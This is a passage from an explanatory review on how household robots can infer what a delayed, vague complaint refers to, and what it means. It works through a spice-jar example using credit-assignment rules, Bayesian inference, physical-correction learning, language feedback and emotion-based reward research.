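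In their own method, people rate afterwards how late they were, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. On the simulated highway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with at least 83% for the other methods. When the researchers replaced people's ratings with the lateness each person had been told to aim for, the figure rose to 58%. People apparently know roughly how late they are, so their ratings are worth recording.

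Zhu and colleagues also describe how a late correction can fail to teach a machine what it should have done earlier. If someone grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to avoid drifting off the road. Similarly, when the parent takes the jars out of the cupboard on Thursday night, the robot might learn where the jars should be but not whether it should have asked on Tuesday.

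### Why a recency rule blames the post

All these methods model how long a watching person takes to react. In much housework, the robot's behaviour is sometimes hidden or its results come late. Knox and Stone left such tasks for future work.

Stretching the window doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a designer takes the idea of a decaying trace and sets the credit to halve every hour. With the post 4 hours old and the jars' move 52, the jars' weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion. A slower decay helps only up to a point:

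| Credit halves every | Share for the post | Share for the jars |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Day | 80% | 20% |
| Week | 55% | 45% |

No rate of decay can give the jars the most credit, because an older action never gets more credit than a newer one. A slower decay also spreads credit to everything else the robot did in those two days, which might include loading the dishwasher, feeding the cat and folding the towels.

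The rule is also wrong to measure the delay from the action instead of from when someone notices its effect. In Mountain Car, the trainer sees each action as it happens, so the delay is just reaction time. At home, most of the delay is the time before anyone notices. If the parent had not needed the jars since Tuesday, they found both the post and the empty counter at about 9 pm on Thursday. Measured from then, both delays are about a minute, so timing can't show which action the complaint was about.

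The robot can consider the jars only if it still has a record of moving them. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compares ways of keeping such records for a robot that has to choose which room to search first. Across ten households, a language model with the full history of sightings chose the right room 85% of the time, compared with 76% and 77% for two memories that kept only written summaries. Looking where the robot last saw its target worked 82% of the time, so recency is a good guide to where something is, though not to what a complaint is about. The study didn't test complaints, but a summary such as "kitchen tidied on Tuesday" wouldn't help a robot that needs to know about the jars.

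### Working back from the words

The alternative is to list the possible causes and ask how probable the parent's words would be under each. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{\sum_{\text{all causes}} P(\text{words} \mid \text{cause}')\,P(\text{cause}')}$$

In this example, the complaint has four possible causes: the jars, the post, the teenager's dishes and a bad day at work. The prior is the probability the robot assigns to each cause before it hears the complaint. The numbers are invented.

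| Cause | Prior | Probability of "can't find anything" | Product | Probability after the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jars | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Post | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Dishes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Bad day | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Recency still has some influence, since the post is more recent and starts with a higher probability than the jars, but the wording of the complaint can now outweigh it. The wording also raises the probability that the robot had anything to do with the complaint from 50% to 80%.

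The result is fragile, though. The jars are ahead of the post by a factor of $\frac{0.2}{0.3}\times\frac{0.5}{0.2}$, or about 1.7. If any one of those four numbers is off by that factor in the wrong direction, the jars lose their lead. For example, if people who have lost their spices say "can't find anything" with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the jars and the post tie at 37.5% each.

Leaving out a cause can do more damage. Suppose the other adult put the scissors away at lunchtime and the robot didn't see it. If every cause on the robot's list is something else, it will always attribute the complaint to the wrong one. A designer could add a catch-all cause, "something else is missing", with a prior of 0.2 and the same 0.5 probability of producing the words. If the other priors shrink in proportion, the catch-all becomes the most probable cause at 38%, and the jars fall to 31%.

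The calculation also leaves out half of the remark. "This kitchen is a joke" fits dirty dishes better than missing jars. If its probability is 0.1 when the cause is the jars, 0.2 for the post, 0.4 for the dishes and 0.3 for the bad day, including it lowers the jars to 27%, behind the post and the dishes at 32% each. But this assumes that the whole remark has a single cause, much as TAMER assumes that each rating has a single target. The parent may well have been cross about the dishes in one sentence and the jars in the next. Treating the two sentences as separate complaints would probably be better.

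The parent's next action could be more informative than any refinement of these numbers. For example, the parent might stare at the spot where the jars used to be. If that is six times as likely when the jars caused the complaint as when anything else did, it raises the probability that the jars are the cause from 50% to 86%. Without such a clue, it may be better to ask than to guess.

### Where the numbers could come from

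The priors could come from the robot's log and from past complaints in the same home. They should also account for how unusual each action was, since people tend to judge an action against what the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports a test of this, in which people trained another virtual dog to reach a goal. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route.

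People rated the dog's first step from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if acceptable and −10.8 if good. By the same logic, a robot that has left the post in the same pile every day for months should assign a lower prior probability to the complaint being about the post than a robot that did so for the first time on Thursday.

A designer could estimate the probability of the words by asking a language model how likely someone would be to say "I can't find anything" for each reason. The estimates may be poor for any particular family, and in the example, a small error is enough to change the result.

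The other option is to learn the probabilities from data. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, did this for physical corrections. They used data from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm that put blocks into coloured holes and sometimes aimed for the wrong one. The data included 3,585 corrections. They trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's path and the hole the person had in mind. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the intended hole from when the person made the correction.

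Combining the timing of a correction with where people grasped the arm and which way they first pushed gave a better guess than timing alone or grasp and push alone, but only when the researchers left out corrections from the last tenth of the movement. When they included these, adding timing made the guess worse than using the grasp and push alone. Many people had waited until the end, when the arm had little left to do, so the timing of their corrections gave little information about the reasons for them. The timing of a complaint made two days after the event would probably give even less.

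A family would need years to produce 3,585 corrections, so a household robot would probably have to start with probabilities from other homes and adjust them slowly.

A robot should also allow for complaints about things that weren't mistakes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes the common assumptions that people intervene only when a robot has strayed significantly from its task and that they can judge accurately whether it needs correcting. Wang and colleagues report from earlier work that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

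### One button and a language model

A robot can sometimes work out what went wrong even if the customer doesn't say. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave restaurant customers a tablet with a single button, which signalled only that something had failed. A language model, GPT-4o, then had to use the customer's order and a list of the robot's actions so far to infer the mistake and choose what to do next. If the robot had just picked up the wrong drink, for instance, the model could direct it to put the drink down and look for the right one.

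The researchers set up a mock restaurant and ran the robot with and without the button, using different participants for each version. Without the button, it delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials, or 55%. With the button, it succeeded in 43 of 50, or 86%.

Only about half of that improvement came from the button. Customers pressed it eight times, and the robot recovered from its mistake each time. Without those recoveries, its success rate would have been 70%, so the rest of the gain must have come from something else, such as easier orders or luck. Eight recoveries is a small sample, but recovering every time is still impressive when the signal doesn't identify the mistake.

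The restaurant robot had a much easier problem than the robot in the kitchen. It had done only a few things, all in the last few minutes, and it had an order to check them against. Pressing the button could only mean the robot had failed, whereas the parent's remark might have nothing to do with the robot. Customers at the event were also watching closely, but some still missed the robot's mistakes or didn't press the button when it made one. Terashima and colleagues expect a lower success rate when people aren't watching constantly.

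A household robot could recreate some of these conditions by keeping a record of what each person asked for. If the parent had once said where the spices should go, the language model could compare Tuesday's move with that instruction. People don't give such instructions for most chores, though.

### A correction or a new command?

Some complaints sound like ordinary instructions. Suppose that on Friday the parent says, "Put the spice jars on the counter." The parent may be correcting Tuesday's move and want the jars to stay there, or may just be about to cook. A robot that mistakes a request for a correction will leave the jars out for good, while one that makes the opposite mistake will put them back in the cupboard after dinner, and the parent will have to complain again on Saturday.

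Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, ran into the same problem when planning a robot that learns from spoken instructions. If someone says "Robot turn to face the doorway" and then "Robot turn 15 degrees to the right", the robot probably didn't turn far enough. But if someone sends the robot into a room and then tells it to face a nearby object, the second instruction may be a correction of where it stopped or a new task.

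The difference matters because their design counts a correction as a negative reward and moving on to the next job as a positive one. A robot that mistakes one for the other learns the opposite of what the person meant.

For now, Hayes and Marge avoid the problem by having users say "No, robot do X" or "Yes, robot do Y next". They suggest that sentiment analysis could eventually help, but their work is still in progress and has no results. People at home won't stick to this formula, so the robot would have to look for other clues. An instruction is more likely to be a correction if it reverses something the robot did on its own initiative or repeats an earlier request in different words. Neither clue is conclusive for the spice jars, since anyone who wants to cook would have to reverse Tuesday's move.

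### Complaints from memory

Someone who complains about a robot in the evening is judging it from memory, unlike someone who watches it work. According to psychology's peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and by how it ended.

Suppose the parent would have rated the robot's work 8 out of 10 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evenings, and 2 on Thursday. The average is 6.5, but Thursday was both the worst evening and the last one, so a parent who judges by the peak and the end will remember the week as a 2. If the parent then says, "You've been useless all week," and the robot spreads the blame evenly over the four days, it will overcorrect even if it has understood every word, because it will mark down three days of work that the parent was happy with at the time.

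The rule has had one indirect test in robotics. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from the block-placing data to study what can be learned from the moments before a correction. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumed that it looks steadily better up to some point and then worse. The steady-decline model predicted the time left before a correction more accurately, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the other model.

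This doesn't count against the peak-end rule at home, because the participants were watching the arm and didn't have to remember anything. The more useful result is that the models generally did better when they compared each moment only with the next one than when they compared every pair of moments in the run-up to a correction. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the timing of a correction may be better evidence of local changes in the robot's behaviour than of how all the earlier moments rank. What people did after they stepped in was particularly useful for working out which hole they wanted.

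If the same holds in a kitchen, the time of the parent's outburst mostly shows when the search for the jars failed, and very little about Tuesday. The robot would learn more about Tuesday by noting people's reactions as they happen. If the parent walked past the clear counter on Tuesday evening and said it looked nice, that remark is better evidence about Tuesday than anything the parent says about the week on Thursday night.

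## What was wrong with that action?

Suppose the robot correctly infers that the parent was complaining about the spice jars. The parent may have objected because the cupboard is too far from the hob, the jars are out of sight, the robot undid an order the parent had kept for years, or it moved the jars without asking.

Putting the jars back on the counter in their old order would probably end the complaint in any of these cases. But the reason for the complaint matters when the robot has to decide where to put other things, such as the oil bottles. If the jars were too far away, a nearer cupboard would do. If the user disliked having them out of sight, the robot should use an open shelf. If the user objected to not being asked, the original cupboard may be fine as long as the robot asks first.

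The best-developed methods for choosing between such explanations come from robot arms that people push while they work.

### Learning from a push

Most robot arms built to work near people give way when someone pushes them and then return to their planned path, as if the push had been an accident. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong weights in its reward function. In one of their tasks, an arm carries a cup too high above a table and the person pushes the arm down.

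The robot first estimates the path that the person wants by bending its own planned path in the direction of the push, while keeping the start and end where they were. It then compares the features of the bent path, $\xi_h$, with those of the original, $\xi_r$, and adjusts its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

As before, $\Phi$ adds up each feature over a whole path. If the bent path runs closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up, and the robot replans the rest of the movement with the new weights. Because the push changes the weights, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to a second one.

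The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In the derivation, the robot starts with a prior belief that the right weights are near its initial ones, and $\alpha$ is the variance of that belief. A large step therefore suits a robot that has little information about the household, but would be too large for one that has served the same family well for two years.

Ten people tried the method on a robot arm that tilted a cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. They pushed with significantly less force, and for less time, than they did with an arm that gave way but didn't learn. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm. They didn't find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One person said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

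In each of these tasks the arm had only one weight to learn, so unlike the kitchen robot, it never had to work out what the person was objecting to.

### One correction, several lessons

To apply the rule to the jars, the robot can treat the complaint as a push that would undo Tuesday's move. Suppose the move increased the jars' distance from the hob by 1, their concealment by 3 and their disorder by 1, on scales that the designer has made comparable. Undoing the move reverses these changes, so with a step of 0.1, the corresponding weights fall by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The robot now penalises all three features, although the parent may have minded only one.

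Losey and colleagues guard against this kind of unintended learning with a second rule, which updates only the feature that changed most. In the kitchen example, that feature is concealment.

| | Full update | One-feature update |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight on distance | −0.1 | 0 |
| Change in the weight on concealment | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Change in the weight on disorder | −0.1 | 0 |
| Added penalty for using the same cupboard again | 1.1 | 0.9 |
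| Added penalty for an open shelf that is just as far away and just as disordered | 0.2 | 0 |

The full update gives the robot a slight penalty for putting the jars on an open shelf. If the parent minded only the concealment, the one-feature update is right to add no such penalty.

If the parent objected to the disorder, however, the one-feature robot has learned nothing useful, and it won't from the next ten complaints either if concealment changes most each time. Ten full updates would lower the weight on disorder by 1, but they would also lower the weight on concealment by 3.

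The one-feature rule is also sensitive to units. If the designer measured distance in centimetres instead of metres and left the other scales alone, the same move would change distance by 100 instead of 1, and the rule would assign all the blame to distance. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling their features to have the same sensitivity. That is manageable for the height and angle of a cup, but it's hard to say how much disorder is equivalent to a metre of distance.

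The one-feature rule makes the most sense when people can't change one thing without disturbing another. Losey and colleagues simulated a clumsy person who tried to bring a cup closer to a table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.2 time steps with the full update, partly to undo what they had taught it by accident, and 3.6 with the one-feature update.

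The results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm that weighed path length, distance to the table and the angle of the cup. When both the distance and the angle were wrong, the one-feature rule produced significantly more accurate weights than the full update. When only the distance was wrong, it preserved the angle's weight, which was already correct, but learned the distance's weight less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo, but they didn't save significant time or effort.

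Losey and colleagues also told the participants which rule the robot was using, so people may have adapted their pushes to that rule. A tired parent is unlikely to complain about one feature at a time to help the robot.

A single correction can mislead the robot in another way, because people sometimes have to make one thing worse to fix another. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had nine people redirect two robot arms that were carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong place. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so their first push squeezed or stretched the bag, and they then moved the other arm to restore its shape. A robot that interpreted the first push alone would infer that the person didn't care about the bag.

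The robot had to choose the correct reward function from three candidates. When it treated each push as a separate event, it chose correctly 31% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It was right 53% of the time when it looked only at the final path, and 82% when it considered the pushes as a sequence.

People at home also fix things in stages. On Thursday night, the parent might pull the jars out in any order to get at the cumin, and not sort them until Saturday. A robot that saw only Thursday's rummaging might infer that order doesn't matter.

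The robot can also learn from which objects the parent moves. Ngui and colleagues point out that when someone moves an object and the robot's own motion stays the same, only that object can explain the change in features. Suppose the parent takes the cumin and paprika out of the cupboard but leaves the cloves and nutmeg. The cupboard is then probably acceptable for some jars, and the robot should look for what the cumin and paprika have in common, such as daily use.

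### When no feature fits the complaint

Both update rules assume that the robot's features include the real fault. Suppose the parent is cross because the robot moved the jars without asking, and the robot has no feature for asking. Each rule will still produce an update and assign most or all of the blame to concealment.

Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate whether any of its explanations is good enough. Instead of fixing $\beta$, the noisily rational model's measure of reliability, in advance, they have the robot infer it together with the weights:

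$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta, \beta)\; b(\theta, \beta)$$

The robot's belief is $b$ before the person's input, $u$, and $b'$ afterwards. If some set of weights makes the input look like a sensible choice, the robot infers a high $\beta$ for those weights. If the input looks nearly random whatever the weights are, it infers a low $\beta$ for all of them. The person may be acting at random, or they may care about something the robot has no feature for.

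This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing an arm, so Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut for corrections. It compares the person's push with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much the person dislikes effort. Someone who wants the cup lower and presses straight down wastes little force, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it a little, but with more force than lowering it requires, so $\hat\beta$ is low if height is the only feature the robot has.

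From $\hat\beta$ and the change in features, the robot estimates $p$, the probability that its features can explain the push, and shrinks its update accordingly. In the notation used above,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big).$$

For the jars, a $p$ of 0.9 would lower the three weights by 0.09, 0.27 and 0.09, almost as much as the full update. A $p$ of 0.1 would lower them by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01, and a $p$ of 0 would leave them unchanged.

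To find out how $\hat\beta$ relates to $p$, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm for purposes the researchers chose. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for the push's purpose. But the other pushes also noticeably changed the robot's known features, so a robot that always learns in full would have learned the wrong things from them.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the height or the angle of a cup, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the feature they were trying to correct. In those tasks, a robot that estimated its own confidence followed paths significantly closer to the right ones than a robot that always learned fully from each correction. When the robot did have the feature, there was no significant difference, so the caution did little harm. Participants also noticed less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but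 they didn't rate it as better at understanding them, which is reasonable, because a robot doesn't learn what a person wanted by ignoring their push.

The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, none of the robot's explanations fitted, and its confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. When it learned from one of those paths, it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

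A wrong hypothesis can fit a single input well, and the more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that one will. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. Pooling all 12 demonstrations reduced the robot's confidence, because some of the other paths had ignored the laptop.

A robot could misread the parent's complaint in the same way. "I can't find anything" sounds very much like a complaint about hidden jars, so the robot would have little reason to suspect that the real fault was not asking. Tuesday's move both hid the jars and was made without permission, just as some of the paths avoided both the laptop and the person.

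To separate the two explanations, the robot needs cases where they predict different reactions. If it moves the oil to an open shelf without asking and the parent complains again, concealment can't be the only problem. If it asks first, puts the flour in a closed cupboard and hears no complaint, that also suggests the parent objected to not being asked, though silence is weak evidence. Such cases might take weeks to arise by chance.

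A complaint like "Stop messing with my stuff" would give the robot more reason for doubt. It doesn't fit distance, concealment or disorder particularly well, so the robot should change the weights very little and look for another explanation.

Still, a designer couldn't reuse the shortcut for $\hat\beta$, because a sentence has no force to measure and no gentlest version to compare it with. The robot could instead estimate how likely the parent would be to say those words under each explanation, and learn little if every probability is low. All the results above come from physical guidance, not complaints. Participants also knew what the researchers wanted the robot to do, and mostly corrected it while it was moving.

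### Learning from whatever people say

People can say directly what was wrong with an action. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in any words they liked. In their online game, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. The other player, who could see what each shape was worth, then sent chat messages. The researchers collected messages from 104 pairs, who each played ten rounds.

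They then built artificial learners. The simplest one, the "literal" learner, splits a message into its sentiment, $\zeta$, and its target, $f$, which records the features that the message is about. It assumes that the sentiment reflects the person's weights on those features, plus some noise:

$$\zeta = f \cdot \theta + \text{noise}$$

Finding the weights is then ordinary regression. Choosing the target is harder and depends on the form of the message. In the table below, the percentages are from the game and the examples are from the kitchen. Some rounds contained more than one form.

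| Form | Share of rounds | Kitchen example | What the learner updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 63% | "That was a bad idea" | Every feature of what the robot did |
| Descriptive | 34% | "I hate having them out of sight" | The feature that the person names |
| Imperative | 6% | "You should have left them on the counter" | The features of the alternative |

When told "That was a bad idea", the robot divides the blame among distance, concealment and disorder in the ratio 1:3:1, as in the full update. "I hate having them out of sight" lets it put all the blame on concealment without a rule of thumb for picking out one feature. Unfortunately, the vaguest form was also the most common. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to simple evaluations as the learner improved.

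Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 new teachers with three artificial learners. The literal learner and a small neural network trained on the earlier conversations each scored 35% of the highest possible score on average. A "pragmatic" learner scored 43%, close to the 44% that human learners had scored, even though the humans could see their scores.

The pragmatic learner did better because it used two extra assumptions about how people talk. It treated a message with no clear sentiment as approval, since a teacher who typed only "pink circles" usually meant they were good. It also lowered its rating of every feature the teacher hadn't mentioned.

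Both assumptions suit the game, but they could cause serious problems in a kitchen. "I can't find anything" contains no plainly negative word, so software that scores sentiment from a word list might well rate it as neutral, and the learner would treat it as approval. A parent who complains about the jars is also saying nothing about clean floors, so a robot that gave clean floors less weight as a result would be overcorrecting.

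The neural network had a different weakness, which matters even more for complaints. It mishandled descriptions with negative sentiment because teachers in the game rarely used them. "I hate having them out of sight" is one such description.

This study is closer to home life than the work with robot arms, because people chose their own words. Some teachers became frustrated with learners who ignored them, and the researchers kept those messages in the data. But the teachers had just watched everything the robot did and earned a bonus if it scored well, whereas someone at home may complain two days later about something they have only just noticed.

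### Finding a feature the robot lacks

The learners in the game could only adjust weights on a fixed list of features. More recent systems use language models to change the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes one called FLEX, which edits a robot's features in three steps. When someone tells a robot arm, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model first checks whether the existing features capture the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it. It then looks for a broader intention and may extend the feature to all electronics. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

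The robot uses the words only to determine which features count. It still learns the weights of those features from demonstrations, so it can't work out from "stay even further away from the laptop" how much further to stay.

The researchers tested FLEX on seven kinds of faulty feature list in a simple simulation, scoring paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. A language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99, so dividing the work into steps made the language model much more dependable.

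Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm, five in a row for each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only added features, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had shown them the path the arm should have taken, so they knew exactly what to correct.

If the parent said, "Don't move my things without asking," a system like FLEX could presumably add a feature for whether the robot had asked, and check it against the robot's own log. "I can't find anything" would be much less likely to produce that feature. If the robot already measures concealment, the language model may repeat the mistake from the laptop example by treating the complaint as covered by the existing features and adding nothing.

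FLEX also depends on the language model's common sense, which works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A language model is likely to infer that people don't want coffee on their laptops, but much less likely to infer that a parent arranges the spices in the order their grandmother's recipes use them.

Other systems infer the missing information from what people do. *Masked IRL* (2025) deals with instructions that leave something out, such as "Stay away". It gives a language model the person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, then prompts it for an instruction that would explain the difference. If the demonstration keeps away from a table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If the parent sets the jars out again with every label facing forward, comparing that arrangement with the robot's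 might turn "I can't find anything" into "Keep the labels visible". However, the method needs a demonstration, and a complaint often comes without one.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to infer why a person behaved differently on two occasions without giving a reason. In its example, someone demonstrates how to throw away a can, but does it differently when there are electronics in the scene. The model proposes hidden preferences, such as "avoid electronics", and gives each a probability. If no preference is clearly the most likely, the robot asks the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot also says which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of them.

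Comparing occasions could help the kitchen robot even when the complaint points to the wrong feature. Suppose that last month the robot asked before moving the flour to the same cupboard, and nobody complained. Both moves hid something, so concealment alone can't explain why only one led to a complaint. A language model given both records might suggest that the parent wants the robot to ask first, or that the parent needs spices every day and hasn't baked since the flour moved.

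## What does the emotion in a complaint tell the agent?

The parent who said "I can't find anything" was also upset, and the robot could probably have heard that in their voice or seen it in their face. Most work on learning from emotion turns it into a reward, counting a smile as a positive number and a scowl as a negative one. Psychologists who study how people understand each other's feelings suggest instead treating an emotion as evidence about what the person wanted and expected.

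### Emotion as a reward

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, tested the reward approach on a simulated robot that searched a maze for food. Food was worth 10 points and everything else 0. A person watched on a screen while a camera tracked nine blue stickers on their face, and software tuned to that person distinguished happy, fearful and neutral expressions. The robot simply added the result to its ordinary reward:

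$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{maze}} + r_{\text{face}}$$

A smile was worth 0.5 points in one version of the experiment and 2 points in two others, and a fearful face counted as a loss of the same amount.

In all three versions, the robot found the food in fewer steps while the person was helping. In two of them, this advantage faded after the person stopped. In the third, it lasted because the robot had also learned to predict the person's facial expression in each situation, and it used these predictions once the person had gone. The same mechanism would also preserve a mistake. If a household robot was folding towels when the parent came home scowling from work, it could go on treating towel-folding as bad long after the parent had cheered up.

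Making faces for the robot was also exhausting. Two hours of smiling at a screen left the person with sore eyes and aching facial muscles, so Broekens limited the feedback to one square of the maze. Emotional feedback is attractive mainly because people give it anyway, and it loses that advantage if they have to perform it.

In a much larger study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a Super Mario character for up to 15 minutes each, and analysed the data from 498 of them. The character learned by the TAMER method, from keys for approval and disapproval, while cameras recorded the trainers' faces. A neural network later predicted which key the person had pressed from two seconds of video around each key press.

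The researchers told some trainers that their expressions would count too, and showed some a leaderboard that compared them with the family or friends they had come with. Both made people's faces more expressive, and the network's guesses more accurate:

| Trainers | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that their faces would count | 70% |
| Shown a leaderboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

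Random guesses were right about half the time. Li and colleagues then retrained the characters on the network's guesses instead of the real key presses. In three of the four groups, the characters did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where trainers had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, the characters scored about 10, compared with about 20 for characters that always received the correct key. So the faces helped substantially only when people were competing and exaggerating.

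These accuracies would be even less useful at home, where most of what a robot does is presumably acceptable. Suppose the parent dislikes one in ten of the robot's actions. In the keys-only group, the network recognised 69% of disapproving moments but also mistook 38% of approving ones for disapproval. At those rates, only 17% of the moments it classed as disapproving would follow an action that the parent disliked. The rates from the most expressive group raise this to only 28%. The test was also easier than home use would be, because the network judged only moments when people had just pressed a key about the character. Li and colleagues point out that someone might be smiling for reasons unrelated to the agent.

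Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied spontaneous reactions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for collecting a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. They paid the observers in proportion to the taxi's score, but didn't ask them to teach it or to react. A neural network learned to predict the points for each event from the observers' face and head movements just before and after it.

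Three kinds of object can be ranked from best to worst in six ways. The taxi used people's reactions to update the probability of each ranking, rather than treating a smile as points. In a live test with ten new people, it did better than random driving in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving.

The network also worked, with some changes, on a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. When Cui and colleagues averaged all the observers' reactions, the network's ranking of the arm's attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A household robot doesn't have a crowd of observers to average over, and its owners have other things to look at. The observers in the study had only the agent to watch and a financial interest in how it did, but their faces were still hard to interpret. When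 six of the researchers tried to rank the taxi's objects from the videos, without knowing what the objects were, only one did significantly better than chance.

Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel (2022), in *Teaching Drones on the Fly*, made facial emotion the only reward. Sixteen people taught a drone which of three commands meant "find the hammer", "find the book" and "find the bottle". The drone was really a set of video clips on a web page. After each clip, the person reacted to a webcam for five seconds, and software estimated the probability $p$ of seven expressions. A fixed formula turned these into a reward, with a neutral face worth nothing:

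$$r = 3p_{\text{happy}} + p_{\text{surprised}} - 2p_{\text{disgusted}} - 2p_{\text{afraid}} - 3p_{\text{angry}} - 3p_{\text{sad}}$$

The drone learned all three commands in 57% of the 21 sessions. Guessing would achieve that about 4% of the time, so people's reactions did help it learn. Some participants' positive and negative reactions were easy to tell apart, but others' overlapped, and many reactions meant as negative produced a positive reward. A statistical model fitted to everyone's expressions still got 20% of them wrong, even though participants were trying to show the drone how they felt.

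Tone of voice can serve as a reward too. In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback* (Kim and Scassellati, 2007), a humanoid robot called Nico learned how a tutor wanted it to wave, using only the approval or disapproval in the tutor's tone. However, Nico had only nine waves to choose from and one tutor, whose voice the researchers had used to train the system.

### Emotion as evidence about expectations

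The drone's formula scores both anger and sadness as −3, so it loses any difference between them. That difference is informative according to appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories that Broekens also discusses. These theories explain an emotion as the result of how a person evaluates an event in relation to their goals, including how good or bad it was and, for example, who was responsible. The same event can therefore make one person angry and another sad. As a rough guide, anger suggests that the person blames someone, and disappointment suggests that something they expected didn't happen.

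*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how observers judge other people's emotions, using a game called Split or Steal. Two players each secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who splits when the other steals may at once feel disappointment at losing the half they expected, envy of what the other player got, and contempt for how the other player behaved. A reward signal would combine all three emotions into one negative number.

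The model predicts these emotions by estimating how the player would evaluate the result. Houlihan (2022) describes this evaluation in terms of utilities (how much the outcome was worth to the player), prediction errors (how far it differed from what they expected) and counterfactuals (what could have happened instead). The player may care about fairness and reputation as well as money.

Observers can also reason in the other direction, from an emotion to its cause. *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015) models people's everyday theories of emotion with Bayesian statistics. A robot can apply Bayes' rule to an emotion as it did to the parent's words, by estimating how probable the emotion would be under each possible cause.

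Suppose the robot in the kitchen is considering three explanations for the parent's complaint. It may have offended the parent by moving the jars without asking. The parent may have been happy to let it choose a place, but it chose a bad cupboard. Or the parent may have had a bad day at work.

| Cause | Prior | Probability of anger | Probability of disappointment | After anger | After disappointment |
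|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved without asking | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 47% | 16% |
| Bad cupboard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 26% | 79% |
| Bad day | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 26% | 5% |

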